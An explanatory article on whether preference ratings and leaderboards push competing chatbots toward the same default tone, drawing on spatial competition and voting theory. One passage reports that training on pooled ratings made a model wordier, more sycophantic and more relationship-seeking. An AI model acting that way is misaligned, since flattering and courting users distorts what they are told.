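# Do ratings push AI models towards the same behaviour?

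## What does it mean for rated AI models to converge?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that write text by predicting what comes next. A developer first trains a model to continue ordinary text, which produces a *base model*. The developer then uses *preference training* to adjust the model to give answers that *raters*, who can be people or other models, score highly. Ratings also determine how finished models rank on public leaderboards. If rival developers all try to please similar raters, their models might come to answer in the same way. The models might also become more different, with each appealing to different people.

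OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows a warm and a neutral answer to a request for job interview tips. The warm answer begins "You've got this" and recommends preparing a few strong stories and practising out loud. The neutral one lists company research, practised responses and relevant examples, with no encouragement. Some people like the encouragement and others prefer answers without it. OpenAI now lets users choose. Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* that the company announced a warmth setting on 19 December 2025, when some users were already complaining about the tone of its latest model.

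This disagreement can be drawn as a line from 0, the tersest possible answer, to 1, the most effusive. "Terse" here means clipped and impersonal, regardless of length, because OpenAI's instruction for the cooler tone is to leave length and completeness alone. Each rater has an *ideal point*, the position they like best, and picks whichever answer is closer to it. If the neutral answer is at 0.2 and the warm one at 0.8, a rater with an ideal point of 0.3 picks the neutral answer (0.1 away, against 0.5 for the warm one), and a rater at 0.7 picks the warm one. Neither is mistaken. A trait that raters want in different amounts is a *contested quality dimension*. A model's position on it is the position of its default answers, before a user changes any settings.

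### Agreed qualities and contested ones

Everyone prefers a more accurate answer to a less accurate one, whereas people can have different ideal points for other traits. Economists say that products differ vertically when everyone agrees which is better, and horizontally when some people prefer one and others prefer another at the same price. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) applies this distinction to language models.

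Ratings data mostly support the distinction. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people scored answers from 21 models. On average, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 16.2. They differed more clearly on length, with 7% asking at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the text-matching rules used to find these requests caught only about a fifth of them. The models also had a length cap, which may explain why more people asked for longer answers. But there were also stable differences between people in how much length raised the scores they gave. The standard deviation between people was 0.17, compared with an average effect of 0.23 on the same scale.

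Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters disagreed over the better answer in 39% of the answer pairs in one human-rated collection and 24% in another. In the samples of disagreements they read, verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and outright errors in 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and raters had to choose between 356 words of considerations and a 53-word answer saying that it depends.

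Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of warmth in a randomised trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered one model's internal activations to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and sociable, and assigned each of 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one version every weekday for four weeks. Ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was peaked at moderate warmth and fell beyond that. For helpfulness, the warm versions scored only 0.22 points out of 100 above the cold ones, well within the margin of error.

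So warmth has a best amount, at least on average. The same peak would appear if everybody liked 0.6, so it doesn't prove that ideal points differ. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. It draws on recurring preferences in PRISM's survey to choose two contrasts for its experiments, one of which is between a warm voice and an impersonal one.

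Suppose that two developers' models both reach 95% on a test of factual accuracy. Every rater rewards accuracy, so both developers have been working to improve it, and their scores could be expected to match whether or not the models have become more alike in manner. One model could still be at 0.2 on the warmth line and the other at 0.8. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that models with similar benchmark scores remain imperfect substitutes commercially, because they differ in traits such as caution, initiative and how much they explain. Evidence of convergence therefore has to come from the dimension that raters disagree about, which here is warmth.

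Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as slightly more factual and informative, so a rater who tries to reward accuracy may also be rewarding length.

### How ratings change a model

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the usual way to train a chatbot on ratings. The developer takes a prompt and samples two answers from a model, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much raters will like the answer. The developer then trains the chatbot, which generates answers for the reward model to score. The training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

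To turn picks into numbers, developers commonly use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. A reward advantage of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting a reward model uses the same formula to infer rewards from raters' choices. If 60% of raters pick the warm interview answer, its best-fitting reward is about 0.41 higher than the other answer's.

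The formula has no term for who is rating. Each answer has one $r$, so all raters share one scale of quality, and any disagreement between them counts as noise. Two very different populations can therefore produce the same rewards. In one, every rater is torn and picks the warm answer six times out of ten. In the other, 60 raters in every 100 have ideal points near 0.8 and always pick the warm answer, while the remaining 40 have ideal points near 0.2 and never do. The warm answer gets 60% of the votes in both. Barreto and colleagues use a 51 to 49 split to show how ignoring such differences affects users. A model that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, and a model that gives each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

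In practice, reward models lose more information about disagreement between raters than the formula requires. A lead of 0.41 still indicates a close vote. But developers often reduce several raters' votes to the majority choice before fitting the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't fix this.

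Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the picks. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with one of Meta's Llama models, using PRISM's pooled ratings and a training formula of the same logistic shape. They then invited 530 of the original raters back to talk to the trained model, and these raters preferred it to the version without the extra training. It had also become wordier, more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, so here the ratings did move a model along contested dimensions, roughly towards the effusive end.

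Leaderboards apply the same formula to whole models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn them into one score per model. Votes influence models only indirectly, through developers who want to rank higher. The votes may also reward different behaviour from other rating pools. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), politeness doesn't seem to help models win general Arena votes, although it does help in PRISM and in another large dataset.

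### What a rating can express

Raters give their judgements in several forms, which resemble the ballots of different voting systems. The list below draws partly on *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on preference training. Competition between models depends a good deal on whether a rater can lower an answer's standing as well as raise it.

| Form of rating | What the rater does | Can the rater penalise? |
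|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | Only by helping the other answer |
| Pairwise choice with extra buttons | Picks one, or marks "tie" or "both are bad" | Yes, if the scoring formula makes use of the button |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of a single answer | Yes |
| Numerical score | Gives an answer a number, such as 1 to 5 | Yes, and by degrees |
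| Best of several | Picks a favourite | No, beyond withholding the pick |
| Best and worst of several | Names a favourite and a least favourite | Yes, one answer |
| Verdict by an automated rater | A model judges, in any of the forms above | Depends on the form |

A rater who has to choose between two answers rewards one and penalises the other with the same vote, even if they dislike both. Chatbot Arena lets raters vote "both are bad", but the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so that vote can't lower both and can count as a tie at most.

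Numerical scores can also lose their penalties before training. Lambert notes that almost everyone trains on pairs, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and keeps the scores separately. PRISM's raters placed each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", worth 1 to 100 points. After conversion into pairs, a 95 against a 90 and a 40 against a 5 both show only that the first answer beat the second. How much the rater disliked the answer that scored 5 never reaches the model, so it can't shape the model's behaviour.

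An *automated rater* is either a reward model or a language model prompted to judge answers. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as raters keep picking a winner on prompts where people disagree. Shen and colleagues instead used an automated critic that either explained what to change in each answer or accepted it as it stood. Accepted answers had no influence on training.

### Narrowing, convergence and position

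"Converge" can refer to several outcomes, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. *Narrowing* means that one model's answers to the same prompt become less varied. *Convergence* proper means that models from different developers take the same position on a contested quality dimension. If they take distinct positions, that is *divergence*. Whether the models converge or diverge, a separate question is where on that dimension they settle.

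Suppose two developers' models, A and B, each answer the interview prompt three times, and someone places every answer on the line from terse to effusive. The first row of the table shows the starting point, and each later row changes one thing.

| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | Range within each model | Gap between their averages | Midpoint of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
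| Start | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Narrowing only | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Convergence only | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shift in position only | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With narrowing alone, each model has lost all its variety, but the two are as far apart as they were at the start. They are easier to tell apart because they no longer both produce some answers at 0.5. With convergence alone, each model varies as much as before, but nobody could tell from the tone of an answer which developer's model wrote it. In the last row, both models have become warmer by 0.1, and a user who noticed only the extra warmth might wrongly conclude that they were becoming the same.

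In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues showed that pooled ratings shifted one model's position. Their experiment included no model from a second developer, so it doesn't show whether rivals under the same ratings would end up alike. A shift in a model's typical answer also doesn't show how much its answers vary. To measure likeness, researchers need to have models from different developers answer the same prompts, preferably many times each, because models with the same average can answer very differently. For example, a model that always answers at 0.5 has the same average as one that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, but a rater with an ideal point of 0.5 would be happy with every answer from the first and none from the second.

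## Why might competitors judged by the same people take the same position?

Economists have studied this problem among competing shops since the 1920s. In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) imagined two sellers of an identical good on a town's main street, with customers spread evenly along it. He noted that the street could represent any trait on which tastes differ, such as the sourness of cider. He concluded that competing sellers become too much alike.

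### Two competitors

Suppose two developers each offer one model and want as many raters as possible to pick it. Each rater picks the model closer to their ideal level of warmth, and prices don't matter for now. The raters' ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and model A sits at 0.2 and model B at 0.8. The raters divide at 0.5, halfway between the models, so each model gets half of the picks.

If A's developer makes A warmer, moving it to 0.4, the dividing line shifts to 0.6 and A gets 60%. A loses no raters at the terse end, because they still find A closer than B. B's developer can respond by moving B to 0.5, which puts the dividing line at 0.45 and gives B 55%. A's developer then does best by moving A to 0.5 as well. If either developer then moved its model away from 0.5, that model would get less than half.

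That resting point is the *median*, the position with half of the raters on each side. An *equilibrium* is an arrangement in which no competitor can gain by moving alone. *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model* (Osborne and Pitchik, 1986) proves that two competitors have only one equilibrium, with both at the median, however unevenly customers are spread. A developer at the median gets at least half of the picks wherever the rival stands. Since the two shares add up to 100%, both developers must get exactly half in equilibrium. If either stood away from the median, the other could get more than half by moving to the median.

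The median can be far from the average. In the divided population from earlier, 60 raters are near 0.8 and 40 are near 0.2. The average ideal point is 0.56, but the median is near 0.8, so both models would end up warm and 40% of raters would like neither.

Hotelling thought this wasteful. If raters are evenly spread and both models are at 0.5, the average rater is 0.25 away from the nearest model. Moving the models to 0.25 and 0.75 would halve that distance, and each developer would still get half of the picks. But either developer could then win more picks by moving its model inwards.

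### Parties and the median voter theorem

Hotelling applied his argument to the Republican and Democratic parties. He thought each made its platform as much like the other's as possible. Anthony Downs developed the idea in 1957. According to *Location Games on Networks* (2016), political scientists have used models with positions but no prices to explain why the parties in a two-party system adopt similar platforms.

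The *median voter theorem*, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948, is a related result, and people often use its name for both. If the options on a ballot lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their ideal point, the median voter's favourite can't lose a majority vote against any other option. For example, everyone at or below the median prefers that option to a warmer one. The theorem doesn't require anyone to propose the median voter's favourite. Hotelling and Downs made the further claim that two competitors would both end up offering it. Their claim depends on there being only two competitors, who care only about votes and know where the median is.

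The leaderboard Chatbot Arena compares two models at a time, so Black's theorem applies to every comparison, however many models are on the site. Suppose that ten developers each want the highest average win rate against the other nine. A model at the median wins at least half of its votes against each rival, so every developer can guarantee a win rate of at least 50%. The ten win rates always average 50%, so no developer can keep a higher one. The only equilibrium has all ten models at the median.

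### Three or more competitors

The result changes when raters pick one favourite from all the models, as people do when they pay for one subscription. If three models are at 0.5, each gets a third of the picks. A developer who moves their model to 0.51 gets almost everyone on the warm side, which is 49.5% of all picks. *Spatial competition with unit-demand functions* (Fournier, Van der Straeten and Weibull, 2020) uses this argument to explain why three or more competitors can't all stay at the median.

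Three competing models have no stable set of positions. A model alone at the outer edge of the group can always gain by moving inwards, so in equilibrium each outermost model must share its position with another. With only three models, all of them would have to be at the same point, and one would then gain by moving away.

Eaton and Lipsey (1975), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered*, worked out what happens with more competitors. The table gives the positions they found for evenly spread raters, and the share of raters each competitor gets as a result.

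| Competitors | Equilibrium positions | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both at 1/2 | 1/2 each |
| 3 | None | – |
| 4 | Two at 1/4, two at 3/4 | 1/4 each |
| 5 | Two at 1/6, one at 1/2, two at 5/6 | 1/6 for each paired model, 1/3 for the middle one |
| 6 or more | Many possible arrangements | Depends on the arrangement |

In these results, competitors pair up but the pairs spread along the line, so all the competitors gather at one point only when there are two of them. Hotelling had expected additional sellers to keep clustering.

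The positions for four and five competitors depend heavily on raters being evenly spread. Osborne and Pitchik point out that an equilibrium can have at most twice as many competitors as there are peaks in the distribution of ideal points. If ideal points bunch around a single peak, no equilibrium can have more than two competitors.

Osborne and Pitchik study competitors who choose their positions at random when no fixed arrangement is stable. With three competitors and customers spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which each competitor picks any position between 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability. In another, one competitor always stands at 1/2 and gets about 40% of the customers, while the other two usually choose positions near 1/4 or 3/4 and get about 30% each. As the number of competitors grows, the distribution of their positions approaches that of the customers. So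 if many developers compete to be users' first choice, they should produce variety roughly in proportion to demand.

### Prices, abstention and extra dimensions

Hotelling's sellers also set prices. He held A's shop in place and argued that B would earn most by opening as close to it as possible, on the side with more customers. d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, found a mistake in this argument. When the two shops are close together, either seller can slightly undercut the other and take all of the other's customers, even those who live beyond the rival shop. The rival can do the same, so prices never settle.

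They then changed one assumption and made the cost of travel grow with the square of the distance. Prices now settle for any pair of shop locations, and the sellers want to move apart until they reach opposite ends of the street. Suppose the shops are at 0.25 and 0.75 and travel costs the distance squared. Each seller charges 0.50, serves half of the customers and earns 0.25. If A moves to 0, it keeps only 46% of the customers, but its price rises to 0.69 and its profit to about 0.32. Distance makes customers less willing to switch, so both sellers can charge more. This could keep developers apart when they sell subscriptions, but it has no effect on ratings, because a rater pays nothing for either answer.

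Competitors can also spread out when people are free to choose neither. Hotelling saw that sellers would keep some distance apart if far-off customers bought less, and Smithies (1941) developed this point. Fournier and colleagues give an exact condition for two firms with fixed prices to both choose the centre, when customers cluster symmetrically around one peak and buy only from firms within a certain distance. That distance must be greater than the distance from the peak at which the density of customers falls to half its maximum.

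Suppose two models stand at the centre and one moves slightly towards the warm end. It gains a strip of raters at the warm edge of its reach whom neither model served before. The line dividing the two models' raters moves half as far as the model does, so it loses a strip half as wide in the middle. The model gains raters overall if the density at the edge is more than half the density at the centre. If ideal points follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, density falls to half its central value about 0.18 from the centre. Models would therefore meet in the middle if people accept anything within 0.2 of their ideal point, and separate if people accept only what is within 0.1. Users who dislike every chatbot's manner can stop using them, but raters who have to choose between two answers can't abstain.

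The median argument also assumes that positions vary along only one line. Suppose that warmth and playfulness both matter, and that three raters have ideal points, with warmth first, of (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8). A model at (0.5, 0.4) loses by two votes to one against a less playful model at (0.5, 0.2). That model loses two to one against a less warm but more playful one at (0.3, 0.4), which in turn loses two to one against the original. Developers who adjusted their models to win these votes could keep cycling through the three positions.

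McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, show that when there are several dimensions, a position can beat or tie every alternative in a majority vote only if the voters who want to move away from it in any range of directions exactly balance those who want to move in the opposite directions. Real raters are unlikely to balance so exactly.

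Prices also affect which positions competitors take. In *The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation*, Ansari, Economides and Steckel (1996) found that two firms that set prices and compete on two or three traits differ as much as possible on one trait and match on the others. Two chatbots could therefore be equally warm because their developers had made them differ in another trait, such as caution.

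### Noisy choice

The argument so far assumes that every rater picks the nearest model. Real choices also depend on things like a well-chosen example or the rater's mood. De Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985) allowed for tastes unrelated to position, which look like noise to someone who sees only the positions, in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*. They found that when this variation is "large enough", any number of firms will gather at the centre and charge more than cost.

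Their model uses the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry, but each rater has their own reward for each answer. For example, a rater's reward for an AI model could be minus the distance between the AI model and the rater's ideal point, divided by a noise level μ. If μ is 0.3, a rater whose ideal point is 0.6 closer to one of two AI models picks that one 88% of the time.

How large is large enough? In a simpler case than theirs, with equal prices and evenly spread raters, a short calculation gives an answer. If $m$ models stand at the centre, no developer gains from a small move away when

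$$\mu \geq \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{m}$$

Without noise, a model that takes a tiny step to one side wins every rater on that side. With noise, the step makes those raters only slightly more likely to pick the model and raters on the other side slightly less likely, and these changes nearly cancel. Two small effects remain. With three or more models, each starts below a 50% share, where the logistic curve bends upwards, so an advantage adds slightly more than an equal disadvantage takes away. This favours moving, in proportion to $(1 - 2/m)/2\mu^2$. But the step also leaves less room, and so fewer raters, on the side the model moved towards. This favours staying, in proportion to $1/\mu$. The model does better by staying when μ meets the condition above.

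The threshold is zero for two models, so they stay together at any noise level. It rises to 0.17 for three, 0.25 for four and 0.3 for five, and approaches 0.5 as the number grows. These thresholds are hard to meet. Five models would stay together only if a rater whose ideal point is 0.2 still picked an answer at 0.8 over one at 0.2 at least about 12% of the time.

Pooled votes can't show whether a population meets this condition, because the totals can be the same whether individual raters are torn or disagree with each other. When several developers compete for first choices, they have a reason to stay together if raters are torn, but a reason to separate if raters are divided. To find out which is the case, a developer would have to look at repeated choices by the same people.

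Whether competitors take the same position also depends on the form of the randomness. In *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (2019), clients again choose partly at random, but the competitors keep a fixed distance from their neighbours.

Competitors are also less likely to stay clustered when one is better than the others. *The Mean Voter Theorem* (Schofield, 2007) adds *valence*, meaning voters' view of a party's quality apart from its policies. Whether all parties stay at the centre depends on how much they differ in valence and how widely voters' views are spread. When they can't all stay there, the parties with lower valence have to move far from the centre. Similarly, the developer of a less accurate chatbot might gain little by copying the warmth of a more accurate one, and do better by appealing to people whom the more accurate one suits badly.

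### How well does this fit AI developers?

Developers have several reasons to take different positions when they compete for users, who pay, can choose among many chatbots and can stop using all of them. Competition for ratings favours the median position instead, because raters usually compare two answers and pay nothing. Some rating schemes also let people mark an answer as bad, but none of the models above includes votes against a competitor.

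Preference training would give even a developer with no competitors a reason to move towards the median rater. In the usual procedure, a rater compares two answers from the same model. If answers differ only in warmth, one with the warmth the median rater prefers will win or tie against any other. Two developers who hired similar raters could therefore arrive at the same position without responding to each other, so similarity between their models wouldn't by itself show that they were competing in the way Hotelling described.

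A developer can also offer several models. Suppose two developers each offer two models, all at the same price, users' preferences are spread evenly between terse and warm, and everyone picks the nearest model. If each developer has one model at 1/4 and one at 3/4, neither can get more than half of the users by moving one or both. The two product ranges are identical, but each includes a terse model and a warm one. Someone who compared only the warm models would miss that variety.

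However, offering more isn't always worthwhile. In *Spatial multiproduct competition*, Kilani and de Palma (2023) show that a second outlet can take customers from the firm's first and intensify price competition. In the simplest case, where two firms can each run up to two outlets, a firm may run only one even if the second costs nothing to open.

Unlike a shop, which has one location for all its customers, a chatbot can change its manner for each user. OpenAI, for example, has a setting that lets users choose how warm its chatbot is. If every developer could match each user's preference, users would get the warmth they wanted from any chatbot, and no model would have a single position on the line. Hotelling briefly considered sellers who treat customers differently, and observed that they could compete fiercely for some customers while making a monopoly profit from others. Default positions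 would still matter for people who never change their settings, and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on anonymous models without setting preferences first.

Finally, developers don't know exactly where raters' ideal points lie. Osborne and Pitchik suggest that firms relying on separate, noisy market surveys could take positions that look random to their rivals, even though no firm is choosing at random. Sampling error would make little difference to two developers who both aim at the median. If ideal points are evenly spread, a survey of 100 raters would typically miss the median by about 0.05, and a survey of 10,000 by about 0.005. Surveying different kinds of people could matter much more. Politeness seems to help models in PRISM but not in general Arena votes, so a developer who aimed at one group's median might miss the other group's median, however many people it surveyed.

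## What changes when judges can penalise as well as reward?

Three or more competitors have a reason to take different positions when each judge only names a favourite. Some voting rules also count last places, and in 1987 the political scientist Gary Cox showed that this can bring any number of competitors together at one position. In *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, Cox (1990) examined how far the median voter theorem extends to other electoral systems. Cox's argument about candidates and voters also applies to anything else that judges rank, including chatbots.

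### Best-rewarding and worst-punishing rules

Cox's 1987 results cover *scoring rules*, in which each judge ranks the competitors and each place in the ranking is worth a fixed number of points. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, explains these results by where in the ranking a competitor gains the most points from moving up one place.

Under a *best-rewarding rule*, a competitor gains most from moving up near the top of a judge's ranking. The simplest example is plurality voting, in which each judge casts one positive vote, so only a rise to first place wins a vote. Under a *worst-punishing rule*, a competitor gains most from moving up near the bottom. In anti-plurality voting, each judge casts one negative vote, so only a rise out of last place makes a difference. The *Borda count* is exactly balanced. It gives 0 points for last place, 1 for the place above,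 2 for the next and so on, so every step up is worth the same.

A chatbot that is much warmer than its rivals will come first with some judges and last with others. Standing out therefore helps it under plurality voting, which counts only first places, but hurts it under anti-plurality voting, which counts only last places.

### How large a group can every competitor ignore?

Myerson quantifies this in a simpler setting with only two positions. Suppose a chatbot can be either terse or warm, a fraction $Q$ of judges prefer warm ones, and all $m$ competitors are currently terse. Rescaling the points so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0 doesn't affect who wins, so let $s_i$ be the rescaled points for place $i$.

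While all the chatbots are terse, judges have no reason to prefer any of them, so each gets the average number of points. If one becomes warm, the judges who prefer warmth put it first and give it 1 point each. Everyone else puts it last and gives it 0. It now gets Q points per judge, so the change pays only if Q is greater than the average. The *threshold of diversity*, written Q*, is the largest share of judges whose preferred position all competitors can ignore in equilibrium:

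$$Q^* = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

| Rule | Rescaled points with four competitors | Q* with m competitors | Q* with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive vote | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/m | 0.1 |
| One negative vote | 1, 1, 1, 0 | (m − 1)/m | 0.9 |
| Borda count | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| One positive and one negative vote of equal weight | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

If there are ten chatbots and each judge casts one positive vote, a developer gains by offering warmth once more than 10% of judges want it. If each judge casts one negative vote instead, all ten chatbots could stay terse even if 89% of judges wanted warmth.

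*Approval voting* lets each judge approve as many competitors as they like, and its threshold is also 1/2. If judges approve every chatbot in the style they prefer, a lone warm one gets approval from a share Q of judges and each terse one from 1 − Q, so the warm one wins when a majority of judges prefer warmth. If judges couldn't choose how many to approve, and each had to approve exactly two chatbots out of ten, Q* would be only 0.2.

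Myerson considers 1/2 the ideal threshold for an election, because competitors then follow the majority. He also argues that sameness does less harm among candidates than among shops, since everyone lives under the winner's policies whoever they voted for. Chatbots are more like shops in this respect, because people can choose which one to use.

The threshold also affects whether competitors provide things that everybody wants. Myerson imagines candidates with a budget of 1 euro per voter, who can either give the money to chosen voters or spend it on something worth B euros to everyone. All of them will promise the shared benefit only if B is greater than 1/Q*. With ten candidates and one positive vote each, a benefit worth 8 euros to everyone isn't enough, because one candidate could promise 9 euros each to a ninth of the voters and get 11% of the votes, more than the equal share of 10%.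 Under the Borda count, any benefit worth more than 2 euros to everyone would be enough.

Elections in Brazil fit the prediction for one positive vote. Each voter chooses one candidate from a party's list, and Myerson cites a 1995 study by Ames, who found that candidates built narrow, separate bases of support and that this weakened their parties' coherence. But this is only one country, and other features of its politics could have had the same effect.

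### Competing on a line with a penalty weight

Cahan and Slinko (2016), in *Electoral Competition under Best-Worst Voting Rules*, also use Hotelling's line from 0 to 1. Each judge gives 1 point to the nearest competitor and takes c points from the furthest, where c is the *penalty weight*. Those in between get nothing. Competitors at the same position share any votes it receives. When c = 0, this is the first-choice contest from the previous section, and as c grows it becomes more like anti-plurality voting.

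All $m$ competitors can stay at one point only if none of them would score higher by moving. At that point, they share the positive and negative votes equally, so each scores (1 − c)/m. If one moves slightly towards the terse end, every judge on that side ranks it first and every judge on the other side ranks it last. A slight move towards the warm end does the reverse. The scores from these two moves always add up to 1 − c, so they average (1 − c)/2.

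If c is below 1, that average is positive, and half of a positive total is more than the equal share each competitor gets by staying in a group of three or more. At least one of the two moves must therefore raise a competitor's score, so the group breaks up. If c is above 1, the total is negative, and taking half of it is worse than taking a smaller share. At the median both moves give exactly half, so neither raises anyone's score and everyone stays. At c = 1 all of these scores are zero, so again nobody has a reason to leave.

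The same comparison shows how far from the median the group can be. For c of 1 or more, all competitors can share any position $x$ that satisfies

$$\frac{m-1+c}{m(1+c)} \;\le\; x \;\le\; 1-\frac{m-1+c}{m(1+c)}$$

For this scoring rule and every other, Cox's 1987 theorem gives a lower limit of 1 − Q* and an upper limit of Q* on the position that competitors can all share. They can therefore all share a position only if Q* is at least 1/2.

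For competitors to keep distinct positions, each outermost position must have at least two of them, as in the first-choice contest. If the tersest group is at $a$ and the warmest is at $b$, judges on the warm side of the midpoint between them rank the terse group last, and its members share those penalties. A member that moves slightly inwards escapes its share completely, because the competitors it left behind are now further from those judges. But it also loses its share of first places from the judges between 0 and $a$.

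For the terse group to stay put, the judges between 0 and $a$ must number at least c times those beyond the midpoint. For the warm group to stay put, the judges between $b$ and 1 must number at least c times those on the terse side of the midpoint. Every judge is on one side of the midpoint or the other, so adding the two conditions gives

$$1-(b-a) \;\ge\; c$$

The outermost groups can therefore be at most 1 − c apart. Once c reaches 1, they can't be apart at all.

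### What the penalty does to positions

With two chatbots at 0.375, two at 0.625 and a penalty weight of 0.5, each chatbot gets a quarter of the first places and a quarter of the last places, so its score is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A chatbot in the terse pair can't raise its score by becoming slightly terser or slightly warmer. If it becomes terser, it gets 37.5% of first places but also 50% of last places, so its score is 0.375 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If it becomes warmer, it gets 12.5% of first places and no last places, which is again 0.125.

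For any c below 1, the same calculation puts the terse pair at (1 + c)/4 and the warm pair the same distance from the other end. With five competitors, the terse pair is at (1 + 2c)/6 and the fifth competitor is in the middle.

| Penalty weight c | Four competitors | Five competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two at 0.25, two at 0.75 | Two at 0.167, one at 0.5, two at 0.833 |
| 0.5 | Two at 0.375, two at 0.625 | Two at 0.333, one at 0.5, two at 0.667 |
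| 1 | All at 0.5 | All at 0.5 |
| 2 | All at one point, anywhere from 0.417 to 0.583 | All at one point, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 |

When the penalty weight c is below 1, Cahan and Slinko find the same groupings as when judges name only a favourite, but closer together. Their conditions imply that each competitor moves a fraction c of the way to the centre from the position it would take if judges named only a favourite, so a penalty weight of 0.5 halves every distance from the centre.

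A penalty also limits how much variety more competitors can bring. When judges name only a favourite, the outermost competitors move closer to the ends of the line as more compete. With a penalty, no competitor is ever within c/2 of either end. At c = 0.5, the quarter of judges who prefer the tersest chatbots and the quarter who prefer the warmest would have no chatbot at their ideal point, even with a hundred to choose from.

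With two competitors, penalties don't change the outcome. Each judge ranks one first and the other last, so a vote against one has the same effect as a vote for the other. A competitor with a share $p$ of first places scores $p - c(1-p)$, where $c$ is the penalty weight. This score rises with $p$ whatever the penalty weight, so both competitors still go to the median.

Three competitors still have no stable arrangement if c is below 1, for the same reason as when judges name only a favourite. At c = 1 all three can settle at the median, so the penalty both brings their positions together and makes them stable.

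### Sharing the blame

Heavy penalties can also keep every competitor at a position that most judges dislike. Suppose that five chatbots are all terse, that 75% of judges prefer warmth, and that each judge casts a single vote against one chatbot. The judges can't tell the five apart by manner, so each gets about 20% of the negative votes. If one becomes warm, the 25% of judges who prefer terseness all vote against it. The other 75% split their votes among the four terse chatbots, which get just under 19% each. The warm chatbot now does worse than before, and worse than the other four, even though most judges prefer its manner.

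Positive votes reduce this problem but don't remove it unless they count as much as negative votes. With five competitors and c = 2, Q* is 0.6, so all five could stay terse even if 55% of judges preferred warmth. Each would score −0.2. A chatbot that became warm would gain 0.55 from its supporters and lose 0.9 from the other 45% of judges, whose negative votes count double, for a score of −0.35.

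The group is safe because judges have a limited number of negative votes to spread across it. If they could mark down every chatbot they disliked, all five would receive the full penalty, and one that became warm would escape it. Developers don't need to agree with each other to stay in the group, because each would lose by changing alone.

On the line, the competitors can share any position in a range, and the theory doesn't predict which one. At c = 2, for example, four chatbots could all stay at 0.42 or all stay at 0.58. Where they settle could depend on where they started.

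### Points for the places in between

Q* shows whether competitors can share a position, but not always what happens if they can't. Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko (2013), in *Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules*, examined rules that give different points to the middle places, and found several under which competitors have no equilibrium at all. One of these is plurality voting with a few points added for second place. If second place is worth between 0 and half as much as first, four or more competitors have no equilibrium.

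That result also affects the first-choice contest, because the points can stand for probabilities. Judges might occasionally pick the second-nearest chatbot over the nearest, rather than giving 0.1 points to their second choice. Even a small chance of this would leave four or five competitors with no stable positions.

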